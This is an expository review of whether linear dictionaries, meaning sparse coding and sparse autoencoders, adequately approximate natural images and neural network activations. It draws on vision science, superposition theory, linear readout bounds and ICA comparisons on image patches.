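# Are linear dictionaries a good enough approximation? Evidence from vision science and neural network interpretability

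## What a linear dictionary is and where it is known to be wrong

A linear dictionary is a fixed set of vectors, called atoms, and it approximates each data point as a weighted sum of them. If the data points are small patches cut from photographs, each atom is a small picture, such as a bright bar on a dark background, and the model describes each patch as a weighted sum of such pictures. Vision scientists adopted these models in the 1990s to describe natural images and the cells of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive visual input, but have since largely moved to hierarchical and deep models. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the numbers inside a trained neural network represent, now fit linear dictionaries to activations. An activation is the vector a network computes at one layer for one input position, which in a language model is a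 word or part of a word.

### The equation and the objective

Write a data point as a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers, and put the $m$ atoms side by side as the columns $d_1,\dots,d_m$ of a matrix $D$. The model is

$$x = Da + e = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i d_i + e$$

The vector $a$ is the code, the list of weights, mostly zero, for how much of each atom goes into this data point. The vector $e$ is the error. Taken alone the equation commits nobody to much, since any $n$ linearly independent atoms can rebuild every $x$ exactly. The content comes from the demand that the code be sparse. For a given dictionary, one looks for the code that minimises

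$$E(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Da\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} |a_i|$$

The first term is the squared error. The second penalizes each coefficient in proportion to its magnitude, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Increasing $\lambda$ makes the codes sparser but increases the error.

Sparse coding learns the atoms along with the codes. For each batch of data, the procedure holds $D$ fixed and finds the best code for each data point, then moves $D$ a small step in the direction that lowers the average of $E$. It repeats these steps with further batches. The lengths of the atoms must be constrained during learning, because doubling an atom's length halves the coefficient it needs and therefore halves the penalty on that coefficient.

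*Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (Belsten, Frady and Olshausen, 2026) gives an example small enough to picture. Each data point is three numbers, the simulated responses of the eye's three types of cone, and the coefficients must be non-negative. With a dictionary of six atoms, the learned atoms were red, green, blue, yellow, black and white. This dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more atoms than the data has dimensions, so many different codes can reconstruct the same point. The sparsity penalty determines which one is used.

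### What Olshausen and Field obtained from photographs

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field fitted 192 atoms to 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American Northwest. They first filtered the photographs so that coarse structure would not dominate the error. The atoms started out random. After about 400,000 presentations, nearly all of them had become short edges and bars, each confined to one part of the patch, with one orientation and one scale.

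Physiologists describe the simple cells of V1 by the same three properties. The learned atoms acquired these properties even though the objective has no term for edges. Principal components analysis, which finds orthogonal directions of greatest variance, does not produce such patterns from the same kind of data, because its components spread over the whole patch. The match between the atoms and real cells was rough in the details. The atoms' bandwidth averaged 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for the cells, and their length-to-width ratio averaged 1.3, compared with about 2.

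The reconstruction left 10% of the variance in the images unexplained. Olshausen and Field also ran the procedure on artificial images that they had assembled from known sparse parts, some of them overlapping, and it recovered the parts. This is evidence that the algorithm works on data for which the equation is true by construction. The same check can't be done on photographs, because nobody knows their true parts.

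### Linear synthesis, nonlinear inference

A linear dictionary is linear only in how it turns codes into data points. That step is a matrix multiplication, so adding two codes adds their reconstructions. Finding the best code for a given data point is not linear. Take two dimensions and three atoms, $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(0,1)$ and the diagonal $d_3=(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, with $\lambda$ small enough that the reconstruction is nearly exact. Among codes that reconstruct a point equally well, the best is the one with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. The best code for $(1,0)$ uses only $d_1$, and the best code for $(0,1)$ uses only $d_2$. Adding these two codes reconstructs $(1,1)$ with coefficients that sum to 2, but $d_3$ alone reconstructs it with a coefficient of $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$. The best code for $(1,1)$ therefore uses neither $d_1$ nor $d_2$.

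Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, suggested that sparse coding could explain the weak nonlinearities in real simple cells. When atoms overlap, a sparse code uses only the ones needed to represent the image, so its coefficients do not respond to the image in a purely linear way. A nonlinear response in a cell therefore does not by itself refute a linear dictionary.

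Optimising a fresh code for every data point is slow, and interpretability researchers have enormous numbers of activations to get through. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) skips the search. It is a small network whose encoder computes the whole code in one forward pass and whose decoder rebuilds the activation linearly:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Da + c$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together, using the same kind of trade-off between error and sparsity. A single layer gives the exact solution if the atoms have length one, are at right angles to each other and take only non-negative coefficients. The minimiser of $E$ is then $a_i=\max(0,\; d_i\cdot x-\lambda)$, which is a ReLU layer with a bias of $-\lambda$. When atoms overlap, the exact coefficients depend on one another. In the 1996 procedure, each active atom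 reduces the coefficients of the atoms it overlaps with until all the coefficients settle. A one-layer encoder computes each coefficient separately, so an SAE can produce a poor code even when its dictionary is good.

### How the equation reached language models

Some neurons in a network respond to only one feature, meaning one property of the input that the network represents. Many others respond to several unrelated things, and in large language models neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study mostly from the AI company Anthropic, explains this in two steps.

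According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent features as directions in activation space, and an activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. If two features are present, with values $f_1$ and $f_2$ and directions $w_1$ and $w_2$, the activation is $f_1w_1+f_2w_2$. This is the dictionary equation, with feature directions as the atoms. The evidence included the arithmetic of word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Network architecture was another reason to expect linear representations, because a typical layer begins with a linear map, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if that feature lies along a direction. The hypothesis only requires the map from features to activations to be linear. The features themselves can be very nonlinear functions of the input, such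 as whether a text mentions a dog as a function of its letters.

The second step is superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions. An $n$-dimensional space has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU. When the features were present nearly all the time, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 for each neighbour. A negative bias followed by a ReLU can remove this interference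 but slightly shrinks the true value, a trade-off that is worthwhile when features rarely occur together.

If activations are sums of sparse features along overlapping directions, then recovering those features is a problem mathematicians had already studied as compressed sensing, in which a long sparse vector is recovered from fewer measurements than it has entries. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes how safety researchers adopted this theory and its main tool, dictionary learning, and arrived at SAEs. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) points out that an SAE's linear decoder expresses the linear representation hypothesis, while a code with more entries than the activation expresses superposition. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, starts from the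 same hypotheses.

The practice predates the argument, though, and Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, trace it back through more than a decade of work on word vectors. In a 2015 study, people were asked to spot the word that did not belong in a group. They were right 57% of the time when the groups came from the raw vectors and 71% when they came from sparse codes of those vectors.

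The toy model proves that superposition can happen in small ReLU networks with sparse inputs, but Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what carries over to real networks. They also conceded that whether a representation counts as linear depends on the choice of features. An apparently nonlinear representation can often be redescribed as a linear one with stranger features. A useful test therefore has to name the features beforehand or measure something that does not depend on that choice, such as the error.

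### Four assumptions, each false somewhere

The equation and its uses rest on four assumptions: contributions add, coefficients are independent, each feature has one dimension, and whatever uses the features reads them linearly. Chris Olah, who had worked on the toy models, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the 2022 definition had conflated two of these, that features add and that each has one dimension. He thought addition was much more important. Most interpretability work could adapt with little change if some features turned out to have several dimensions, but a failure of addition would send the field "back to the drawing board".

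For photographs, addition fails wherever one thing stands in front of another. Suppose that a surface of brightness 0.8 covers part of a surface of brightness 0.5. At a pixel in the overlap the camera records 0.8, because the front surface hides the other. A dictionary with one atom for each surface gives $0.8+0.5=1.3$, brighter than anything in the scene. Lee, Mumford and Huang (2001), in *Occlusion Models for Natural Images*, put the two rules next to each other. Where $b_i$ is the brightness of surface $i$, the value at pixel $p$ is

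$$J(p)=\sum_{i\ \text{covering}\ p} b_i \quad\text{(transparent)}, \qquad I(p)=b_{\text{nearest at}\ p}\quad\text{(opaque)}$$

Most objects in the world are opaque, so in an image they occlude what is behind them rather than add to it (Pitkow, 2010, *Exact feature probabilities in images with occlusion*).

A linear dictionary can correct the overlap with a third atom worth $-0.5$ there, since $0.8+0.5-0.5=0.8$. But the outline of the overlap depends on where the two surfaces lie. A fixed dictionary would need a separate correction for every arrangement, or would have to build one from many small atoms, so either the dictionary and the code grow or the error remains. Changing how the components are combined helps only partly. Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013), in *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?*, replaced the sum at each pixel with the component that has the largest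 magnitude, which gives the correct 0.8 in this example. But if the darker surface is in front, the camera records 0.5, while the maximum is still 0.8 and the sum is still 1.3. Lee and colleagues still considered linear models a good first approximation, though one that misses features such as T-junctions and contours broken up by an object in front.

Addition may approximate how a network's activations combine even though it fails for pixels. Klindt and colleagues took pictures of an elephant, a pink ball and the two together, and compared the sum of the first two with the third, both in pixels and in the activations of a vision transformer, a network that classifies images. In the network, the sum pointed in nearly the same direction as the activation for the combined picture. Over ten such examples, the similarity was clearly above the baseline in the network ($p<10^{-5}$) but not in pixel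 space ($p\approx0.88$). Ten examples are few, and the measure, cosine similarity, compares only the directions of vectors, not their lengths. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the occlusion objection applies to networks.

The penalty is a sum of separate terms, one per coefficient. This corresponds to treating the coefficients as independent, with $P(a)=\prod_i p(a_i)$, so that a large coefficient on one atom gives no information about the others. Images violate this assumption because, as Pitkow notes, illumination and surface properties raise and lower the contrast of many local features together, which gives the outputs of image filters a shared variance. Olshausen and Field knew that dependence remained in their codes, and asked whether it might explain the more complex cells further along the visual pathway.

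Compass headings show why a feature might need more than one dimension. Headings of 359 and 1 degrees are close together, but a single axis from 0 to 360 puts them at opposite ends. Keeping them together takes a circle, which has two dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) argues that language models have multidimensional features too, after others had found circles and lattices in toy networks. On Olah's account, a whole circular feature can still be added to other features, and each point on the circle can grow or shrink along its own ray. But with such features, we can no longer assume that each dictionary atom is one feature.

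Linear reading fails as soon as features share dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the smallest case, two sparse features stored in one number. Let both be non-negative and usually zero, with equal variance $\sigma^2$, independent of each other, and let $h=f_1-f_2$. The best linear estimate of $f_1$ from $h$ explains a share

$$R^2=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f_1,h)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f_1)\,\mathrm{Var}(h)}=\frac{\sigma^4}{\sigma^2\cdot 2\sigma^2}=\frac{1}{2}$$

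of its variance, however rare the features are. A ReLU does far better: $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ equals $f_1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ equals $f_2$ except when both features are present at once. If each is present with probability $p$, that happens with probability $p^2$, and the unexplained share shrinks towards zero as $p$ does. The same gap appears at scale. According to Shi and colleagues, a linear map that must recover every combination of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number active at once, while sparse optimisation can manage with a width proportional to that number, up to a logarithm. So superposition, the main reason for fitting dictionaries to networks, is itself at odds with linear reading. More exotic schemes exist too, such as the small recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues, a counterexample that *Llama Scope* cites, which mark an item's place in a sequence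 by magnitude instead of direction.

All four assumptions are false in some cases, so one more counterexample does little to show whether a linear dictionary is good enough. That depends on how much the dictionary misses and whether someone needs the part it misses. In the occlusion example, a patch that lies wholly inside the front surface can have no error. The errors are concentrated where surfaces overlap and along their borders, which is also where an image carries most of its evidence about the shapes of things. An average error, such as 10% of the variance, would be the same whether the missing tenth was film grain or the outline of a face.

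## Deciding what the approximation must be adequate for

Whether a missing tenth of the variance matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from the dictionary. People use linear dictionaries to support three claims, and each requires more of the approximation than the one before.

### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is that the dictionary summarises the data, meaning that a few atoms at a time can closely reconstruct each data point. A stronger claim is that the atoms are the variables the system represents. Under this claim, if an SAE has an atom that is active on French text, then "French" is a variable in the network and not only a label for a group of similar texts. The strongest claim is that sums of atoms and linear reads describe how the system computes. A linear read is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, which is what each neuron in the next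 layer receives before it applies its nonlinearity. For V1, the second claim would be that cells signal the coefficients of the atoms, and the third would be that weighted sums of those signals account for what later cells do.

An error can be harmless for the first claim and fatal for the third. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates with mean zero, $s$ with variance 99 and $t$ with variance 1. The topic of a sentence sets $s$, and whether the sentence contains a "not" sets $t$. A dictionary with the single atom $(1,0)$ rebuilds $s$ exactly and misses $t$, so it leaves 1% of the variance unexplained, which is excellent for a summary. Now let a neuron in the next layer read the activation with weights $w$. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction changes the neuron's input by

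$$w\cdot x - w\cdot Da = w\cdot e$$

If $w=(1,0)$, the change is zero. If $w=(0,10)$, the neuron depends only on $t$, and the reconstruction gives it a constant zero whether or not the sentence contains a "not". The 1% is the same in both cases, so we can't tell which one applies without the weights of the later layers.

A low error does not establish the second claim either. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, imagines a network that represents coloured shapes with six atoms, three for colours and three for shapes. A larger dictionary could have nine atoms, one for each combination. Both dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly. If the six directions are perpendicular and have length one, the sparsity penalty is lower with the nine atoms, just as it was lower with one diagonal atom than with two separate ones for the point $(1,1)$. But none of the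 nine atoms represents red on its own, so a later neuron that responds to red would need input from three of them.

### Some features, or all of them

Smith noticed that researchers state the linear representation hypothesis in a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that "some or many" of the features a network uses correspond to atoms, while the strong version is that all or the vast majority do. He considered the weak version well supported and the strong one much more speculative, since finding many linear features is not strong evidence that the rest are linear too.

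Smith distinguished both versions from a further assumption, monosemanticity, that each atom has one meaning a person can understand in isolation. A network could satisfy the strong version without being monosemantic. For example, the counter in a program's loop is a variable with a definite job, but it matches nothing in the program's input or output. Only the strong version and monosemanticity together imply that a large enough catalogue of atoms would describe the whole model. One proposal for establishing that a model is safe, which Smith traced to *Toy Models of Superposition* among other places, is to list every feature and check whether each is safe. This proposal depends on such a catalogue describing the whole model. Looking for a single example of worrying behaviour requires much weaker assumptions, because one linear feature can be informative whatever the others are like.

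Smith's deepest objection to the strong version comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know a rule tacitly, by acting in accordance with it, without storing it anywhere. If a chess player consults a mental picture of the board, something must still pick a move on it, and adding more pictures only postpones the problem. Smith's example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations. If it prefers a move because of a very deep search, there may be no vector that represents the reason. Smith would be fairly surprised to find such a search inside a language model's weights. The example shows that tacit knowledge is possible, but not how much of it language models have.

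In a reply to the post, one reader doubted that current methods could distinguish a network with nonlinear features from one whose features are linear but incomprehensible. The reader had also found that many concepts did not steer well, meaning that adding a vector to the activations did not change the model's behaviour as intended, and took this as weak evidence against the strong version. Smith agreed that linearity and interpretability are logically separate. He added that a strong hypothesis ought to make strong predictions, and that this one seemed to predict that wide enough SAEs would converge on one true set of features. He knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models.

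Another reader gave a reason to expect directions. If a network combines properties freely and also makes decisions about them in the same layer, each decision has a boundary, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary is a linear feature. Smith thought the question was empirical, and that the best reason to believe in linear representations was the number of robust examples people had found. Even if it holds, the reader's argument covers only the properties that a layer makes decisions about. Both arguments support the weak version but do little to support the strong one.

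### Storing features and reading them

A network could satisfy the strong version completely and still fail the third claim, because a later layer may be unable to read linearly what an earlier layer stored linearly. Elhage and colleagues had treated the two as going together. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate them. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of atoms, $x=Da$, where $a_i$ is now the true value of feature $i$. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a read vector $b_i$ for which

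$$|b_i\cdot x-a_i|<\epsilon$$

on every input, where $\epsilon$ is the error one is willing to accept.

Let $m$ be the number of features, $k$ the largest number active at once and $n$ the number of dimensions. If the reader may use any method, including a search for the sparsest code, classical compressed sensing guarantees recovery with $n=O(k\log(m/k))$, meaning some constant times that expression. For linear reads, Garg and colleagues prove that

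$$n=O_\epsilon\!\left(k^2\log m\right)\ \text{is enough, and}\quad n=\Omega_\epsilon\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}\right)\ \text{is necessary.}$$

Here $\Omega$ means at least a constant times the expression, and both constants depend on $\epsilon$. The results assume that the activation is exactly a sum of atoms, that feature values lie between $-1$ and $1$, and that the reads must work for every combination of $k$ features. The lower bound also assumes $\epsilon$ is not extremely small.

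The upper bound uses atoms chosen at random so that every pair has an inner product below $\epsilon/k$. At most $k$ features can interfere with a read, so their contributions total less than $\epsilon$. The lower bound starts from a table of all the inner products $b_i\cdot d_j$. The table has rank at most $n$, but a table with values near 1 on its diagonal and tiny values everywhere else needs a high rank. If $n$ is too small, every large group of features must therefore contain a pair that interferes. Counting these pairs yields one feature with at least $2k$ interfering neighbours, at least $k$ of which interfere with the same sign. When those $k$ are active together, the read is off by more than $\epsilon$.

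The lower bound on the number of dimensions barely changes when features are either present or absent and the readout only has to distinguish the two with a threshold. Adding a bias and an increasing activation function to the readout does not lower the bound. The one-layer encoder of an SAE has this form, so the limit applies to it too.

The bounds leave their constants unspecified, but it is easy to calculate typical interference. Draw the atoms at random with length one, and read each feature with its own atom:

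$$d_i\cdot x=a_i+\sum_{j\neq i}a_j\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

Each inner product $d_i\cdot d_j$ has mean zero and variance $1/n$. If $k$ features are active at strength 1, the other $k-1$ add noise to the reading of each one, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(k-1)/n}$. In 2,000 dimensions this is $\sqrt{50/2000}\approx0.16$ with 51 active features, and $\sqrt{500/2000}=0.5$ with 501.

Suppose the reader counts a feature as present when its reading is above 0.5. With 501 active features, about one in six absent features passes this threshold by chance. With 51 active features, only about 0.08% do, but if the network stores 100,000 features, that still produces roughly 80 false alarms alongside the 51 features present. Throughout, the dictionary is perfect by the standard of the first claim, since the activation is exactly the sum of its atoms, and the errors come entirely from how the features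 are read.

These are typical figures, and a guarantee requires far more dimensions. To keep the error below 0.5 for every combination of 51 active features out of 100,000, the formula in the upper-bound proof gives about 480,000 dimensions. A network may not need such a guarantee if the combinations with larger errors never occur in real text. The quadratic bound's effect on real models therefore depends on which features occur together, which the theorem does not cover.

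A feature's own atom is also not always the best vector for reading it. Let the atom for "cat" be $(1,0)$ and the atom for "happy" be $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. Reading "cat" with its own atom picks up 0.71 from every happy text, but the read vector $(1,-1)$ gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". Garg and colleagues prove that in high dimensions a feature's atom and its read vector can be almost perpendicular, although the two must nearly coincide if both have length close to one. People have wondered whether an SAE's encoder weights or its decoder atoms are the true feature directions. On this account, a feature has one direction for writing, which matters for steering, and another for reading, which matters for a linear probe (a linear classifier trained with labels).

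### The worry that nothing could refute it

If atoms can be added without limit, no data can contradict a linear dictionary. In the extreme case, with one atom for each data point, every code has a single nonzero entry and the error is zero, but nobody has learned anything. Smith credits Leo Gao of OpenAI with noting this limit. *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses a similar "memorization solution", which explains a toy network by its behaviour on each possible input. The post warns that if the toy network were a circuit inside a larger one, SAE training might even select the memorising features, because they could give lower error and sparser codes.

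Testing on new data can reveal pure memorisation but not a milder form of it. If a feature's values lie on a circle, a dictionary with 32 atoms spaced evenly around the circle can describe each point using only the nearest atom. The average error is about 0.3% of the variance, on new points as well as old ones. The dictionary fits well even though the network has one circular feature rather than 32 separate ones. Elhage and colleagues conceded that a determined defender of the hypothesis can also redefine the features until they are linear. The hypothesis is open to refutation only if its supporters specify beforehand how many atoms there may be, how many may be active at once, or what a second dictionary fitted to the same network should contain.

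### Linearity as a constraint

One answer to the worry is that nonlinear alternatives can be even harder to refute. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examine causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The researcher picks a variable in the algorithm, such as "the first two items are equal", and trains an invertible map from activations to new coordinates, one block of which should hold that variable. She runs the network on two inputs, replaces the block in the first run with the block from the second, maps the result back to an activation and lets the first run finish. The test succeeds for that pair of inputs if the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

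Researchers usually restrict the map to a linear one. Sutter and colleagues prove that without any restriction, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
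- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers only swaps of values that real inputs can produce, and it shows only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn one from limited data. The map in the proof requires perfect information about the network and the activations, which Sutter and colleagues describe as an extreme form of overfitting.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that learning such a map is often possible. In one task, the model had to name the recipient in sentences where one person gives something to another. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones learned the task. With a nonlinear map, the swaps succeeded 100% of the time at every size, even when the models' weights were still random and they could not have been implementing any algorithm for the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear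 maps came close to perfect only after full training, and their success rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. On a simpler task about equality, the most complex map exceeded 80% on a small random network.

However, every kind of map failed when the proposed algorithm simply copied the first item, with the success rate staying near 50%. Follow-up experiments suggested that the nonlinear map was too small, because the information seemed to be present in the activations.

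Linear maps are therefore useful partly because they can fail. That is a reason to constrain the maps, but it equally supports any other constraint that has the same effect. If a network stores a variable on a curve, a linear test will miss it, while a flexible test may find it whether or not the network uses it. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a level of flexibility between the two. Their linear maps are also rotations and reflections, which leave the number of dimensions unchanged. An overcomplete dictionary with a nonlinear encoder has far more freedom, so a linear decoder alone doesn't give it the same protection against finding variables the network doesn't use.

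### A theory that makes predictions

The other answer is to derive consequences from the hypothesis and check them. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, postulate that there is a true dictionary of $M$ atoms. Every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ of them, with non-negative coefficients. They also assume that for some fixed $\gamma>0$,

$$\lVert Dv\rVert_2\ge\gamma\lVert v\rVert_2$$

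for every vector $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. The difference between two codes is such a vector, so different codes must give different activations.

Their uniqueness theorem also assumes richness, which means that for every set of $K$ features, some inputs use exactly those features, in proportions so varied that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all. Given richness, no other dictionary that meets the same conditions can match every activation exactly with the same $M$ and $K$, or with fewer than $K$ atoms at a time. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ atoms must use at least $2K$ of them on some input. Richness also rules out the one-atom-per-point dictionary when $K$ is at least 2, because single-atom codes cover only finitely many lines and rich data cannot all lie on them.

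Smith's coloured shapes show why the theorem needs rich data. If every object has one colour and one shape, no input is both red and blue, so the data are not rich and nothing rules out the nine-atom dictionary. Many properties in language also exclude each other, and the theorem does not apply in those cases.

A real SAE has fewer atoms than the true dictionary and fits the data only approximately. For this case Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all features except the $m$ most common. A learned dictionary with $m$ atoms recovers every feature for which

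$$p_i\ge C\,T(m)$$

with a constant $C$ that does not depend on $m$ or $M$. Larger dictionaries should then keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. The assumptions are again strong. Exactly $K$ features are active on every input, no feature's presence guarantees another's, feature strengths vary over their whole range, and the learned dictionary uses the correct $K$ and comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. A further theorem relaxes the second condition for simple hierarchies, in which a specific feature always brings a general one with it.

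The theory predicts that small SAEs share many atoms with all larger ones, that SAEs trained on different texts share atoms, and that large enough SAEs recover both general features and their specific cases. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms. They counted two atoms as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

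| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Atoms persist as the SAE grows | 73% and 69% of the atoms in 4,096-atom SAEs had a match in all five larger ones |
| Atoms persist across training texts | SAEs shared 26–59% of their atoms; principal components shared at most 15%, with a median of 1% |
| Large SAEs recover general and specific features | Average recovery was best at the two largest sizes, for word prefixes, places and species |

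The first row is directly relevant to the convergence that Smith looked for but did not find. If SAEs had divided the data in a new way at every size, few atoms would have survived five enlargements. But the prediction was only that "many" would survive, so it is unclear what percentage would have counted against the theory. The proven guarantee is also far weaker than the result. If the prevalence of features falls as the inverse square of their rank, the theorem guarantees only on the order of $\sqrt m$ recovered atoms, which for $m=4{,}096$ is 64 times an unknown constant.

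The theory can also explain failures. When an atom mixes several features, or a general feature disappears in a medium-sized SAE, Peng and colleagues attribute this to a dictionary with too few atoms or a code with too few active ones. They have some evidence for this. The feature for words beginning with "a" became harder to recover as the SAE grew and then easier again, and the dip vanished when the smaller SAEs could use as many active atoms as the largest. But nobody knows the true $M$ or $K$, so someone could blame almost any bad result on the wrong settings.

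Even complete success on these tests would support only the second claim. An embedding is a model's final output, so no later layer uses it, and the experiments cannot show whether networks compute with the atoms. Peng and colleagues suggest activations inside language models as a natural next test.

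## Testing the fit to natural images

We can test whether a linear dictionary summarises photographs using image statistics alone, without brain data. Any $n$ linearly independent atoms can rebuild every patch exactly, so we only need to test the assumption that the coefficients are sparse and independent of one another. Independent component analysis (ICA) isolates this assumption. It uses exactly $n$ atoms, so the code is $y=Wx$ with $W=D^{-1}$, and it chooses $W$ to make the coefficients as independent as possible. On natural images, ICA yields short oriented edges much like those of Olshausen and Field.

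### Measures of fit

Multi-information measures the dependence left between the coefficients:

$$I(y)=\sum_j h(y_j)-h(y)$$

Here $h$ is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. Suppose two coefficients are each 0 or 1 equally often and always equal. Each has one bit of entropy and the pair also has one bit, so the multi-information is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ bit. If the coefficients were independent, it would be zero. The joint entropy $h(y)$ is very hard to estimate when $y$ has a hundred entries. But a linear transform with determinant one leaves the joint entropy unchanged, so comparing two such transforms requires only the entropies of the individual coefficients.

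The average log-loss applies to any model that assigns a probability density $\hat p$ to each patch:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2\hat p(y)]=h(y)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,\hat p)$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if the model's density equals the true density $p$. Researchers compute the average log-loss on patches not used for fitting, and a lower value is better. If a model treats the coefficients as independent, the divergence is the multi-information plus any misfit in the distributions of individual coefficients. Log-loss is more general than multi-information because it can also score models that do not assume independence.

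Neither measure distinguishes detail worth keeping from detail one could discard. A rate-distortion curve does, using a simple standard, squared pixel error. To compute the curve, one rounds each coefficient to a multiple of some step size, counts the bits needed to store the rounded values, rebuilds the patch from them and measures the error. A larger step saves bits but increases the error, so varying the step traces out the curve.

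### How much oriented filters gain

According to an old hypothesis, early visual neurons reduce the redundancy in their input. If V1 cells prefer oriented edges for this reason, oriented filters should remove much more redundancy than other filters. Earlier estimates of this advantage ranged from under 5% to over 100%, and Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2008) tried to resolve the disagreement in *Natural Image Coding in V1*.

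They chose the colour photographs on which Wachtler, Lee and Sejnowski had reported the largest advantage. These show natural scenes from around Bristol and from the greenhouses of its botanical gardens. They cut about 40,000 patches of 7 by 7 pixels, with three values per pixel for the eye's three types of cone. They took the logarithm of the intensities, separated out each patch's mean, and repeated everything on grey versions of the same patches. All results are averages over ten pairs of training and test sets.

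All the transforms that they compared remove every correlation between coefficients. Let the patches have covariance $C=U\Lambda U^\top$, where the columns of $U$ are the principal components and $\Lambda$ holds their variances. Up to an overall scale, the transforms have the form

$$W=V\Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top$$

The factor $\Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top$ whitens the data, meaning it makes the coefficients uncorrelated with equal variance. They stay uncorrelated under any rotation $V$. Principal components analysis (PCA) uses no rotation. Symmetric whitening sets $V=U$, which produces spots with a contrasting surround, like the receptive fields of cells in the retina. Random whitening draws $V$ at random. ICA searches for the $V$ with the lowest multi-information, and is the only one of the four methods that produces localised, oriented edges.

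| Model | Extra redundancy removed, colour | Extra redundancy removed, grey | Log-loss, colour | Log-loss, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random whitening | baseline | baseline | 1.95 | 1.94 |
| Symmetric whitening | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.86 | 1.90 |
| PCA | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.87 | 1.90 |
| ICA | 3.2% | 2.4% | 1.78 | 1.85 |
| Spherical model | not applicable | not applicable | 1.67 | 1.65 |

The log-losses are in bits per coefficient. Each percentage is the difference between the redundancy removed by a transform and by random whitening, as a share of the total that the transform removes from the raw pixels. On colour patches, random whitening removed 4.07 bits per coefficient and ICA removed 4.20, so the search for the best rotation contributed about 3% of the total. The advantage stayed at about 3% for larger patches.

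Eichhorn and colleagues could not reproduce the gain of over 100%, even on the same images. They could not find out why, because the earlier papers did not make their estimation procedure clear. But they calculated that the gain had to be below 15%, using the figures those papers reported for how sharply peaked the coefficients' distributions were.

Although the gain is only 3%, ICA is clearly a better statistical model than random whitening, because its log-loss is 0.16 bits per coefficient lower, which adds up to about 24 bits over a whole colour patch. The gain is a much less convincing reason for a brain to build oriented cells, since almost any decorrelating filters would remove nearly as much redundancy. The percentage also doesn't show how much redundancy linear transforms cannot remove. Eichhorn and colleagues cite two attempts to estimate that amount without a model. One found that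 dependence beyond correlation adds very little, while the other found that it adds more than the correlations do.

The last row of the table is the most damaging to ICA. The spherical model takes a whitened patch $y$ and considers only its length $r=\lVert y\rVert_2$, so all patches of the same length have the same density. The lengths follow a gamma distribution,

$$p(r)=\frac{r^{\,a-1}e^{-r/b}}{b^{\,a}\,\Gamma(a)}$$

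with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. After whitening, ICA has 10,440 free parameters on the colour patches. Yet the spherical model improved on random whitening by 1.7 times as much as ICA did in colour, and by 3.3 times as much in grey. Rotating the filters changes nothing in the spherical model, so it fits equally well whether they are edges or noise.

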